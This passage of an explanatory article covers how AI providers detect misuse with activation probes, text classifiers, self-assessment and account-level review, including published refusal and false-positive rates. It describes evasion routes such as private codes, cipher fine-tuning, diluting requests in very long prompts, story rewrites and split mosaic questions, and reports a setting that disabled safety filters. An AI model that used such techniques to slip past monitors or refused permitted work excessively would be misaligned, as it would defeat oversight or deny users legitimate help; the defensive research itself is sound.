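Suppose a tiny model has three activations per token, and training set the weights to 2, −1 and 3 and the constant to −2. For a token with activations 1.5, 0.5 and 1, the raw score is 3 − 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 3.5, which gives a probability of 97%. For a token with activations 0.2, 1 and 0.1, the raw score is −2.3, which gives 9%.

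One token can get a high score by accident, as "lemon" might in a shopping list. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens:

**z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16**

If "lemon" scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it score −2 each, "lemon" alone would give a probability of 99.97%, but the average across all 16 tokens is about −1.4, which gives 20%. Sixteen tokens that each score only 1 give 73%, so steady, moderate evidence counts for more than one spike. In the researchers' tests, windows of about 16 tokens worked best. Once the probe is in use, a running average that favours recent tokens replaces the window, because it requires storing only one number.

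Averaging scores across tokens works better for long technical answers than for party games. "Take the blue box" is only about four tokens long, so a dozen harmless tokens before it could pull the average below the threshold.

### Why a harmless opening should not count against the probe

As with the first-generation output classifier, the training labels apply to whole exchanges, so an ordinary loss pushes the score for a harmless opening towards the fraction of replies with that kind of opening that turn out harmful. But the opening doesn't show whether the reply will be harmful, and the probe also scores every later token, so the score can stay low until there is better evidence.

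Cunningham and colleagues allow it to wait by giving each position a different weight, vₜ, in the loss:

**loss = Σ vₜ × BCE(y, p̄ₜ)**

**vₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) ÷ Σ e^(z̄ₛ/τ), summed over all positions s**

Here p̄ₜ is the probability calculated from the averaged score, and y is the label of the exchange. The softmax weights add up to 1, and the positions with the highest scores get most of the total. The setting τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those positions, and the researchers set it to 1.

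Suppose a reply has just two positions, an opening with an averaged score of −4 and a later passage with an averaged score of 3:

| Position | Averaged score | Share of the weight | Error if the reply is harmful | Error if the reply is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −4 | 0.1% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Later passage | 3 | 99.9% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If the reply is harmful, the probe is right to give a low score at the opening and a high one at the leak. Equal weights still give a loss of 2.03, almost all of it from the opening, while softmax weights give 0.05. If the reply is harmless, the high score on the later passage is a false alarm, and softmax weights raise the loss from 1.53 to 3.05. The larger penalty suits a streaming filter, because a single false alarm can end the reply.

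Weighting positions by the probe's confidence in either direction would bring the problem back. The probe classifies the opening as harmless with high confidence, so the opening would get a large weight and training would penalize the probe for a correct classification.

In tests on past jailbreak attempts, averaging and softmax weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it further. The combination also did better than the running-maximum method that Anthropic had used to train its first output classifiers. The best probe, which read every layer, let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that read fewer layers let through more.

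### Testing the idea on encoded text

If the hypothesis is right, a probe should fail on coded text that the model can't decode, because the model's activations don't contain the hidden meaning. Once the model learns the code, the same probe should start to work without being retrained.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers trained probes to recognise harmful biology requests, then encoded the users' messages with five ciphers that the model had probably never learned. They measured the probes with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect probe gets 100%.

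The probes scored between 57% and 67% on the encoded messages, not much better than guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to read and write each cipher, using encoded chatbot conversations and explanations of the cipher, but did not change the probes. The scores rose to between 96% and 99%, close to the 99.9% that the researchers' own probe design achieved on plain text.

The probe's low scores before fine-tuning are less worrying than they look, because it failed mainly on questions the model couldn't decode and so couldn't usefully answer. The difficult cases are probably those where a model understands enough of a code to help but represents the meaning less clearly than it would in plain text.

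A probe that He and colleagues trained only on English exchanges scored 99.66% on exchanges in other languages, almost the same as the 99.74% for one trained on a mixture. A probe should therefore recognise "Zitrone" almost as easily as "lemon", provided the guarded model knows German.

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, recovered a model's encoded reasoning from its internal activity. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a simple letter cipher and its final answers in ordinary English. They then used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activations into the words they point to most strongly. The logit lens translated much of the encoded reasoning, most accurately in the middle to late layers. An automatic system built on this technique could reconstruct whole passages without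 being given the cipher. The plain meaning of the reasoning was therefore available inside the model, even though the model wrote only the encoded version.

### Protecting a fine-tuning service

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which a customer could use to teach the model a private code. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) tested whether monitors could still catch harmful requests afterwards. They used Llama 3.1 70B and seven codes. Five of the codes visibly scramble the text, and the other two produce what looks like harmless verse.

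| Monitor | Harmful requests caught, scrambled text | Harmful requests caught, text that looks like verse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
| A Claude Sonnet model told to watch for codes | 100% | 46% and 81% |
| The fine-tuned model checking its own input | 99.7–99.9% | 87% and 89% |
| Probe | 97–100% | 100% and 99% |

The Claude model caught every scrambled message because its instructions told it to reject encrypted text, and scrambled text is easy to spot. Verse contained far fewer clues. The probe did well on both, including one family of codes missing from its training data.

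However, every encoded request in the test was harmful, and every harmless request was in plain text. A probe could have got these results by detecting that the model was decoding something, whether or not the message was harmful. Such a probe would also block harmless encoded messages, such as the riddles that guests at the party swap in code.

Another result from the study fits this explanation. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on codes it had not seen, and adding a single family of codes to its training data improved it greatly. Youstra and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe learned to recognise harm in any form, but it could instead have learned to recognise decoding, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

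The probes from He and colleagues transferred to new ciphers without any such training, which seems to contradict the result for plain text. Their training data may explain the difference, because it came from an Anthropic collection of split requests and disguised replies, so the probes had already learned from other disguises. If so, a provider that wants its probe to work on codes should train it on varied disguises but may not need an example of every code.

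None of these three studies separately measured a private code such as "the blue box", where an ordinary phrase takes on a new meaning in one chat. The model has to make the same sort of connection between the phrase and its meaning, so the results are encouraging, but they don't establish that a probe would catch such a code. People can also evade a probe by designing text to keep its scores low, and neither He and colleagues nor Youstra and colleagues tested their probes against someone trying to do this.

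Youstra and colleagues found that the information a probe uses is spread widely through the activations. They trained a probe, removed the pattern it relied on, and trained another on what remained, repeating this 500 times. The first 100 probes were almost perfect, and probes stayed better than chance until about the 300th. Any single probe therefore uses only a small part of the available evidence and may miss harm that another would catch.

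### A forbidden subject or a forbidden answer?

In the party game, the probe had to tell whether the model was giving the lemon away or merely processing the word. He and colleagues tested for a similar weakness with 448 harmless prompts, such as requests to solve a crossword clue, correct a typo or explain where a word comes from. Each prompt contained one of 64 alarming biological terms. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on ordinary test data. A text classifier did too, which suggests the problem comes partly from training and not only from reading activations.

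The researchers blame how earlier probes combine evidence. Softmax weighting concentrates on the few highest scores, so a single passage full of technical terms can decide the outcome. Their own design averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so one brief spike isn't enough to decide it. The design also penalises uneven scores in harmless exchanges during training.

On the biology tests, the new design raised the score for Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 82%. The score is a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters most to a provider. The prompts with alarming terms remained difficult, and the new design improved ordinary AUROC on them by only 1.5 percentage points.

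In one persistent error, most of the probes flagged players as harmful for requesting tips on a computer game about spreading a disease. The players were discussing in detail how to infect a population, and only the context made it harmless. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) argues that this is a general limit, and that probes are better at detecting risk than at judging context. It cites similar findings in regulatory compliance, where probes and guard models often detected broad signs of a violation but failed to apply a given rule to the situation.

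### What a probe costs, and what it adds

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma 3 models to illustrate how little computation a probe adds. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers and needs one multiplication and one addition for each number:

**2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token**

Running the small 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

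Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with the two classifiers from their earlier cascade on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. They set all three to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller text classifier and almost matched the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, which fits what He and colleagues found about technical terms.

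An earlier study by Anthropic also found that reusing activations could replace a separate classifier. Its best method added one extra layer of computation and slightly outperformed a standalone classifier that needed about 25% more computing. Because the test attacks had targeted other systems, the study warned against trusting such results before people had tried to defeat the new classifiers.

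Probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how a probe and two text classifiers ranked the jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The two text classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with the larger one. Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the larger text classifier stopped far more attacks than using either alone, while averaging the two text classifiers helped only a little.

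The researchers chose the best mixture for each pair using the same exchanges they tested it on, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. The effect is probably small for the probe, because a half-and-half mixture worked almost as well.

All three were trained on the same pool of exchanges, so the probe's different mistakes probably come from its input. But its advantages over the text classifier are that it uses activations instead of text and that those activations come from Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku. The gain could come partly from Sonnet 4's better processing of ordinary text, so the gain alone isn't evidence that the probe finds hidden meanings.

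### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues' final system combines a probe with a text classifier. Like OpenAI's activation classifiers, the probe runs on all traffic while the guarded model writes. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the text classifier, which is built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and reads both the prompt and the reply. In a December 2025 test on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation required.

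In the earlier cascade, the second classifier decided alone whether to block a flagged exchange. In the new one, the probe still has a say:

**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

These are raw scores, before the formula that turns them into probabilities. Suppose a guest set up the blue box code in an earlier chat, and the app gives the saved agreement to the guarded model but not to the text classifier. The model now replies, "Grate the blue box over the fish." The classifier finds this odd but probably harmless and scores it −2, or 12%. The probe reads the activations of a model that has the agreement and scores it 3, or 95%. The final score is:

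**0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−2) = 0.75**

That is a probability of 68%. The threshold is 50%, so the system blocks the reply, which the text classifier alone would have let through.

The classifier can also overrule the probe. If a guest writing a crossword asks for a clue to "lemonade", the word might push the probe's score to 1. The classifier scores this innocent request −4, so the final score is −1.25, or 22%, and the guest gets a clue. But if the probe's score is too low, the classifier never runs on the exchange and can't correct the mistake.

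Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

This is the lowest rate of any system in the study, at 0.5 per 100,000 attempts, but it is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier cascade's rate of 0.9, red-teamers would have found about 1.7. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, the chance of finding one or none at that rate is about 48%, so the result doesn't show that the new system is more robust than the cascade. The evidence that it improves on the original separate classifiers is stronger but still uncertain. At their rate, the expected number is 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none is about 12%. There is better evidence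 that the new system is more efficient, since it did at least roughly as well as the cascade with an eighth of the computing.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini, published in the same month, found more weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to separate from the questions programmers and security teams ask every day. They tested the probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on its replies, so the results are evidence about hidden requests but not direct evidence about disguised outputs.

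The researchers trained most of the probes on short text only, because activations from long prompts take up so much memory. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, made by placing a request before, after or among large amounts of computer code. The simplest probe, which averages its scores over the whole prompt, missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones.

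For example, suppose each token in a 1,000-token request scores 5, and each of the other 899,000 tokens in the prompt scores −1. The average score is −0.993, compared with −1 without the request. Both correspond to a probability of about 27%, so no practical threshold could separate them.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. That wasn't enough either, because hundreds of thousands of small weights still add up. Kramár and colleagues tried several remedies:

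- **Keep only the highest scores.** A design called MultiMax ignores everything except the highest-scoring tokens, so harmless text can't dilute them. But a long prompt also offers hundreds of thousands of chances for a harmless token to score high by accident.
- **Average over short stretches.** The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average of every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. This reduces the effect of accidental spikes, much as Anthropic's 16-token average does.
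- **Search for a better design automatically.** AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, tried about 2,500 designs. It rediscovered the idea behind MultiMax on its own.
- **Train on long prompts.** This worked well for the attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
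|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers chose the rolling-window probe for further tests. It solved most of the problem without being trained on any long prompts. On these three measures, it did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when used to judge the prompt, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

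Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Flash in a cascade. The probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and Flash decides the uncertain cases. Anthropic's system, by contrast, sends all high scores to the second classifier and combines the two scores. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either one alone, although the margins of error are wide. They also report that a cascade of this kind can make fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since used the findings to put probes into its public Gemini products.

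### Jailbreaks and longer conversations

The same rolling-window probe did much worse on some other attacks:

| Attacks | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Requests that turn harmful over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe missed twice as many of the rewritten requests as the judge did, and those requests are the closest the study comes to disguised ones. This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that a probe finds the meaning whenever the model understands it. The meaning may be present in the activations, but the probe must have learned to recognize it there.

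The design of these probes may also have contributed. They read a single middle layer, whereas Cunningham and colleagues got better results from reading every layer. They also ran before the model had written anything. Anthropic found that split requests often became easier to detect once the model started to reply, and the same may be true of a request hidden in a story. Kramár and colleagues also set a high threshold to avoid flagging ordinary users. A lower threshold would catch more of the stories but would also stop more harmless prompts.

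In the longer conversations, the user starts with innocent or ambiguous security questions and gradually moves on to harmful ones. The training data included only 41 attacks of this kind, compared with 1,928 short ones, so more examples might help. Flash caught more of these attacks than the probe, but it also flagged 19.7% of harmless conversations on similar topics, while the probe flagged 11.5%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they leave jailbreaks and multi-turn chats as open problems.

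## What can no check of a single reply catch, and what runs behind it?

More training examples would probably help Google's probe with stories and long conversations. Some researchers have asked more generally whether any filter could catch every harmful reply and block nothing else. There are several proofs that none can, but each depends on its own definition of harm and assumptions about the model.

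Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a filter as a rule. If a reply belongs to a set of permitted texts, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with a permitted text, such as "I am unable to answer". A syntactic filter defines the set by the characters in the text, as a word list does, while a semantic filter defines it by meaning. Their main result concerns semantic filters that read only the reply, under three conditions:

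- The model can apply any code that a user describes.
- The filter doesn't know which code, if any, the user has in mind.
- If a text is forbidden, so is any encoded version that the recipient can decode.

Under these conditions, the filter has to permit either everything or nothing. In the party game, a guest and the model could have made any sentence a code for the lemon, including "Take the blue box" and "No more hints until after the cake", so a filter that must block every possible leak has to block every sentence.

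The proof treats a reply that could be coded the same as one that probably is. A real classifier has to tell them apart to block "Squeeze the blue box over the fish" and allow the remark about the cake. The theorem shows that such a classifier will sometimes be wrong, but it doesn't give an error rate. Glukhov and colleagues note that the result doesn't cover filters that also read the prompt, and that they didn't study filters that use the model's internal representations.

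Glukhov and colleagues have a second result, about replies that contain computer programs. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers and replies, because computers have limited memory and replies have limited length. But Glukhov and colleagues cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

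### When the filter has less computing power than the model

Providers want filters that cost much less to run than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study what that saving gives up. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a set amount of computing to solve, even with many processors. The researchers published a revised version in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. Its two main theorems differ in what the filter reads and how powerful it is:

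| | Theorem about prompts | Theorem about replies |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter reads | The prompt | The prompt and the reply |
| The filter's computing power | Much less than the model's | Can be more than the model's |
| What the researchers choose for the proof | A model and a source of harmful prompts | A model and a measure of harm |
| Result | The filter can't tell these prompts from innocent ones | The filter can't tell this model's harmful replies from harmless ones |

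Both theorems show only that some model exists for which the filter fails, and that model need not be Claude or GPT. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They answer that a filter imposed from outside, for instance by a regulator, has to work on every model, so one counterexample rules out a guarantee. That is a good argument against certifying a filter for all models, but a weaker one against a provider that builds and tests a filter for one model of its own.

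The theorem about replies also depends on an unusual kind of harm. Ball and colleagues imagine a measure that scores a reply by its long-term consequences. Neither the model nor the filter has access to it, and computing it may take far longer than either can run. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. They acknowledge that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a weapon are closer to that easy case, since they are useful only if somebody can read and follow them.

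Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter can guarantee safety without access to the model's internals. An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the reply together, but it is still an external filter, so the same limit applies. A probe has access to the internals, so the theorems don't apply to it, but that doesn't prove a probe will succeed.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the work as showing that there will always be a way through any filter. It doesn't follow that filters are useless, though a reader could easily take it that way.

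### Why an imperfect filter is still worth having

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a similar result in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. Suppose a model can produce every finite text. Then a perfect guard, which blocks all forbidden texts and nothing else, exists only if some algorithm can decide for every text whether it is forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on all false statements of arithmetic does not, nor does a ban on every program that would ever perform a harmful action. When a rule fails this condition, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run.

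A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden reply and almost never blocks a permitted one. It allows a long list of common harmless replies and blocks everything else. They also show that no general method can compile such lists for every rule, so the first result proves only that a good guard exists. Real models also stop at a maximum length, which limits the set of possible replies. A perfect guard for a limited set exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it.

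A low average error rate offers less protection against attackers, because they look for the replies that the filter gets wrong. Amer and colleagues express this as a lower limit on the expected loss:

**expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ**

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden reply past the guard, and λ is the harm that reply does. Suppose 1 in 10,000 chats comes from a guest determined to learn the secret word, and 5% of those attempts succeed. In 10 million chats, the filter lets through 50 leaks, or 0.0005% of the traffic. A better filter that cuts the success rate to 0.5% lets through five, so it is worth having even if the rate can never reach zero.

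The US standards agency, NIST, draws a similar lesson from a proof that its scientist Apostol Vassilev published in 2026. He proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't include a way to find a prompt that works, and an attacker's search might take a minute or many months. Vassilev therefore recommends constant red teaming and regular updates, so that the search takes more resources than attackers have, and preparing to limit the damage when something gets through.

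A filter can sometimes have exact control if it checks actions instead of text. Suppose the party's organiser lets the model unlock the prize cupboard by sending a command. A monitor that receives every command can always stop "unlock" without interpreting the conversation. Amer and colleagues prove that this works for any fixed list of harmful actions, as long as the monitor observes every action and can stop it. Such a monitor doesn't help when a person reads the reply and does the harm themselves.

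### When every reply is harmless

A guest could also learn the secret word by playing twenty questions. The model answers "Yes" to "Is it a fruit?" and "Is it yellow?" Each answer can halve the number of words that remain, so ten answers are enough to pick one word out of 1,000 (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the guest asks each question in a separate chat, no single chat reveals that the word is "lemon".

Unlike "the blue box", which stands for the lemon, a single "Yes" has no secret meaning for a better classifier to find. A filter could block answers to every question about the word, but that would make the game impossible to play.

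Glukhov and colleagues call this kind of request a mosaic prompt. They argue that a filter can't stop it by judging texts one at a time, even if it allows only two different replies, because enough yes or no answers can convey any message. The whole request never appears in one chat either, so reading the prompt doesn't help.

The user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone who already knows what to spell learns nothing from a model that supplies letters of the alphabet. They think the risk has to be judged case by case, and it is greater when the pieces are the hard part and assembly is easy.

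In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes an operation that Anthropic included in its September 2026 threat report. The attackers targeted about 50 organisations, split the tasks among several AI agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

In what Anthropic calls high-risk dual use, such as developing software exploits, a security team and a criminal may ask for the same thing. A provider may be able to tell them apart by their accounts' other activity, but only if someone has kept a record of it.

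### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Anthropic has run one such wider check, called self-assessment, since June 2026. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain that after each reply the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then records:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
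- what kind of harm it involves
- how high a priority it should have for human review
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence reason for the assessment

The user sees none of this. It takes little computation, because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computation at less than 2%.

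Claude also has all the text it used to write the reply, including any saved agreement about the blue box, which a separate exchange classifier might never receive. The assessor is as powerful as the model it guards, so it doesn't have the disadvantage described in Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompts. But it still judges one conversation at a time, so ten chats with one yes-or-no question each could all pass.

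At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so harm that neither flags doesn't count as a miss.

Models get better at self-assessment as they become more capable. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%, both at a 1% false positive rate. The researchers also removed from the training data all examples of certain harms, such as financial fraud. Claude still caught at least 80% of the fraud, which suggests that it wasn't just matching familiar cases.

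O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method relies on a model to report on itself. If a jailbreak has led Claude to treat a request as innocent, Claude may still treat it as innocent when it assesses the conversation. A separate classifier is less capable, but the jailbreak hasn't already misled it. O'Shei expects companies to use self-assessment alongside controls that the model can't bypass with anything it says.

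Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so its mistakes are not all the same as the other filters'. In one case, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In another, it led to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. These cases are good evidence that self-assessment finds large-scale misuse, but weaker evidence that it catches people who try to deceive it. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Anthropic accepts it may miss such people.

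### Why a silent flag differs from a block

Anthropic doesn't use self-assessment to stop replies. When the researchers tried it as a real-time block, attacks succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 79% without it, according to the article in 凤凰网. So although self-assessment finds 94% of high-priority misuse in ordinary traffic, it may stop only about a third of the determined attacks that would otherwise succeed.

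Part of the reason is that a block tells the attacker which wording failed. Suppose a check catches each of a guest's attempts with a probability of 78%, and the guest tries ten times. If the check blocks, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is:

**1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 92%**

If the check only logs attempts without blocking them, it logs about eight of the ten, and the guest doesn't find out which. Trying again helps the guest get past a check that blocks, but it also makes the guest easier to find in a later review.

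A silent check flags a reply without blocking it, so by the time anyone reads the flag, the user already has the answer. Later review is therefore most useful against misuse that goes on for days or weeks, such as a scam, where closing the account prevents most of the harm. It offers little protection on subjects where one answer is enough to do the damage, and there a provider still needs a filter that blocks.

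A later review can also tolerate more false positives than a block can. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. At the rates for Fable 5, self-assessment would flag 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. If every flagged conversation were blocked, the harmless ones would make up about 1% of traffic, many times the share that Anthropic's exchange classifier refused.

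In a review, the flags are only a starting point. Each night, Anthropic's system groups them by organisation and passes accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. Here is how well a simplified version of this would work, if an account has ten conversations a day and the system reports it after three flags:

| Type of account | Chance of a flag per conversation | Chance of three or more flags |
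|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1% | 0.01% |
| Toxicology teacher | 10% | 7% |
| Someone misusing the model every time | 78% | More than 99.9% |

Grouping removes nearly all the accidental flags on ordinary users. It works less well for the teacher, whose false positives recur because the subject causes them. It also misses someone who has one harmful conversation a month.

### Checks on accounts, and repairs after a bypass

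OpenAI also has automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. According to C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, Anthropic combines summaries of many interactions to look for large-scale harm such as influence operations. Only this kind of check could connect ten separate answers about the secret word. But if a guest put half the questions to another company's model, neither provider would have the full set.

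Once a reviewer confirms misuse, the provider can act against the account. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* lists slower access, suspension and permanent closure among the penalties. A banned user may try to sign up again under another name, so Anthropic also tries to block fraudulent new accounts.

Providers use what they find to repair their filters. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a defence and tests again. It also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to continue after the release. Anthropic runs bug bounties and accepts jailbreak reports by email. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers.

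Retraining works when the text itself contains some sign of the harm. A classifier that missed "the sour yellow fruit" can learn to catch it from a few new examples. But if the provider labelled every "Yes" from the game of twenty questions as harmful, the classifier would also block harmless replies, such as a "Yes" to someone asking whether the shops are open.

### Who keeps the conversations?

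A check can compare a conversation with one from last week only if both have been stored. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would store all prompts and replies from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days. Many business customers had expected it to store nothing. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had predicted the policy would be unpopular and might hurt its business, and that customers did complain.

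Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced an alternative in September, and a public beta opened on 23 November. Conversations are still kept for 30 days, but in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with keys that the customer holds. Automated software scans them for signs of attacks spread over several requests. When it finds something, it opens a Safety Case listing the type of harm and the relevant transcripts. The customer's security team reads those transcripts and reports back. Anthropic receives the alert and some data about it, but not the conversations.

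This arrangement suits cases of stolen passwords, which Anthropic gives as one reason for monitoring. If a thief uses a bank's account, each request may look ordinary even though the pattern of use changes. The bank is the victim, so it has good reason to investigate. The arrangement is weaker if the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the customer then investigates itself and Anthropic can't read the text to check the customer's answer. If an operation used several customers' accounts, the evidence would also be split among separate stores.

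OpenAI offers eligible customers zero data retention on its most advanced models. It is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from the company even while its systems process them. OpenAI would then have to run any safety checks inside the protected system, and its staff couldn't review the text later.

Stored conversations can reveal failures that nobody noticed at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use disabled Anthropic's biology filters for contractors. Anthropic lists real-time classifiers and later monitoring as separate parts of its safeguards, but the setting turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic could check whether anyone had exploited the gap only because the raw transcripts still existed. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search them, and the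 model marked 1,197 as high risk, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams.

The loss of privacy falls largely on people who did nothing wrong. In the example of a million conversations, 93% of the flagged ones were harmless. If a silent check wrongly flags a private conversation about an illness or a lawsuit, the provider may keep it for investigation, and the user will probably never know. Grouping flags by account reduces how many harmless conversations reviewers read, and customer-controlled storage changes who reads them. But Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is for businesses, so someone chatting with Claude at home still has to trust Anthropic with the record.

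## What does a stricter filter cost harmless users?

A provider can catch more disguised replies by making its filter stricter, but the filter will then block more harmless text that looks disguised. When it blocks a harmless conversation, the user loses the answer as well as the bit of privacy they would lose if a silent check flagged it.

Odd wording is one of the few clues that harm is disguised in a reply, but it also appears in riddles, allegories, nonsense verse, literal translations and program code that assembles a sentence from fragments. A novelist may also invent a whole vocabulary for a fictional drug. Ordinary science is plainly worded, but a filter may still mistake it for dangerous science because the two share much of their vocabulary.

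### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a filter reads 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest:

- harmful exchanges flagged: 95
- harmless exchanges flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000
- share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 2%

The filter blocks only one in 2,000 harmless exchanges, yet about 98% of the exchanges it blocks are harmless, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1. Halving the false positive rate would raise the harmful share of blocked exchanges to only about 4%. A cascade can lower the false positive rate, but the harmful share of what it blocks would still depend on how rare harmful exchanges are.

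Suppose the five missed exchanges all use disguised wording, and 1 harmless exchange in 200 is worded just as oddly. If the provider blocks everything worded that oddly, it catches the last five but also blocks about 50,000 more harmless exchanges. That is 10,000 false positives for each additional catch, compared with about 53 for each of the first 95.

Whether a stricter filter is worth the extra false positives depends on the harm it prevents. A provider might accept 10,000 false positives to stop one useful answer about a nerve agent, but not to stop one insult. It also depends on what harmless users lose when they are flagged. An answer from a weaker model is usually better than a refusal, so a provider that responds to flags by switching to a weaker model can reasonably flag more.

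### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

Anthropic's researchers have published refusal rates for several versions of their weapons filters. This table shows what each rate would mean for 10 million exchanges:

| System | Published rate | Blocked per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype from the bug bounty | About 44% | 4,400,000 |
| Improved version with the same rules | About 1.74% | 174,000 |
| Chemical-weapons version | 0.38 percentage points above the unguarded model | 38,000 extra |
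| Separate classifiers, as rebuilt for the 2026 study | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 3,800 |
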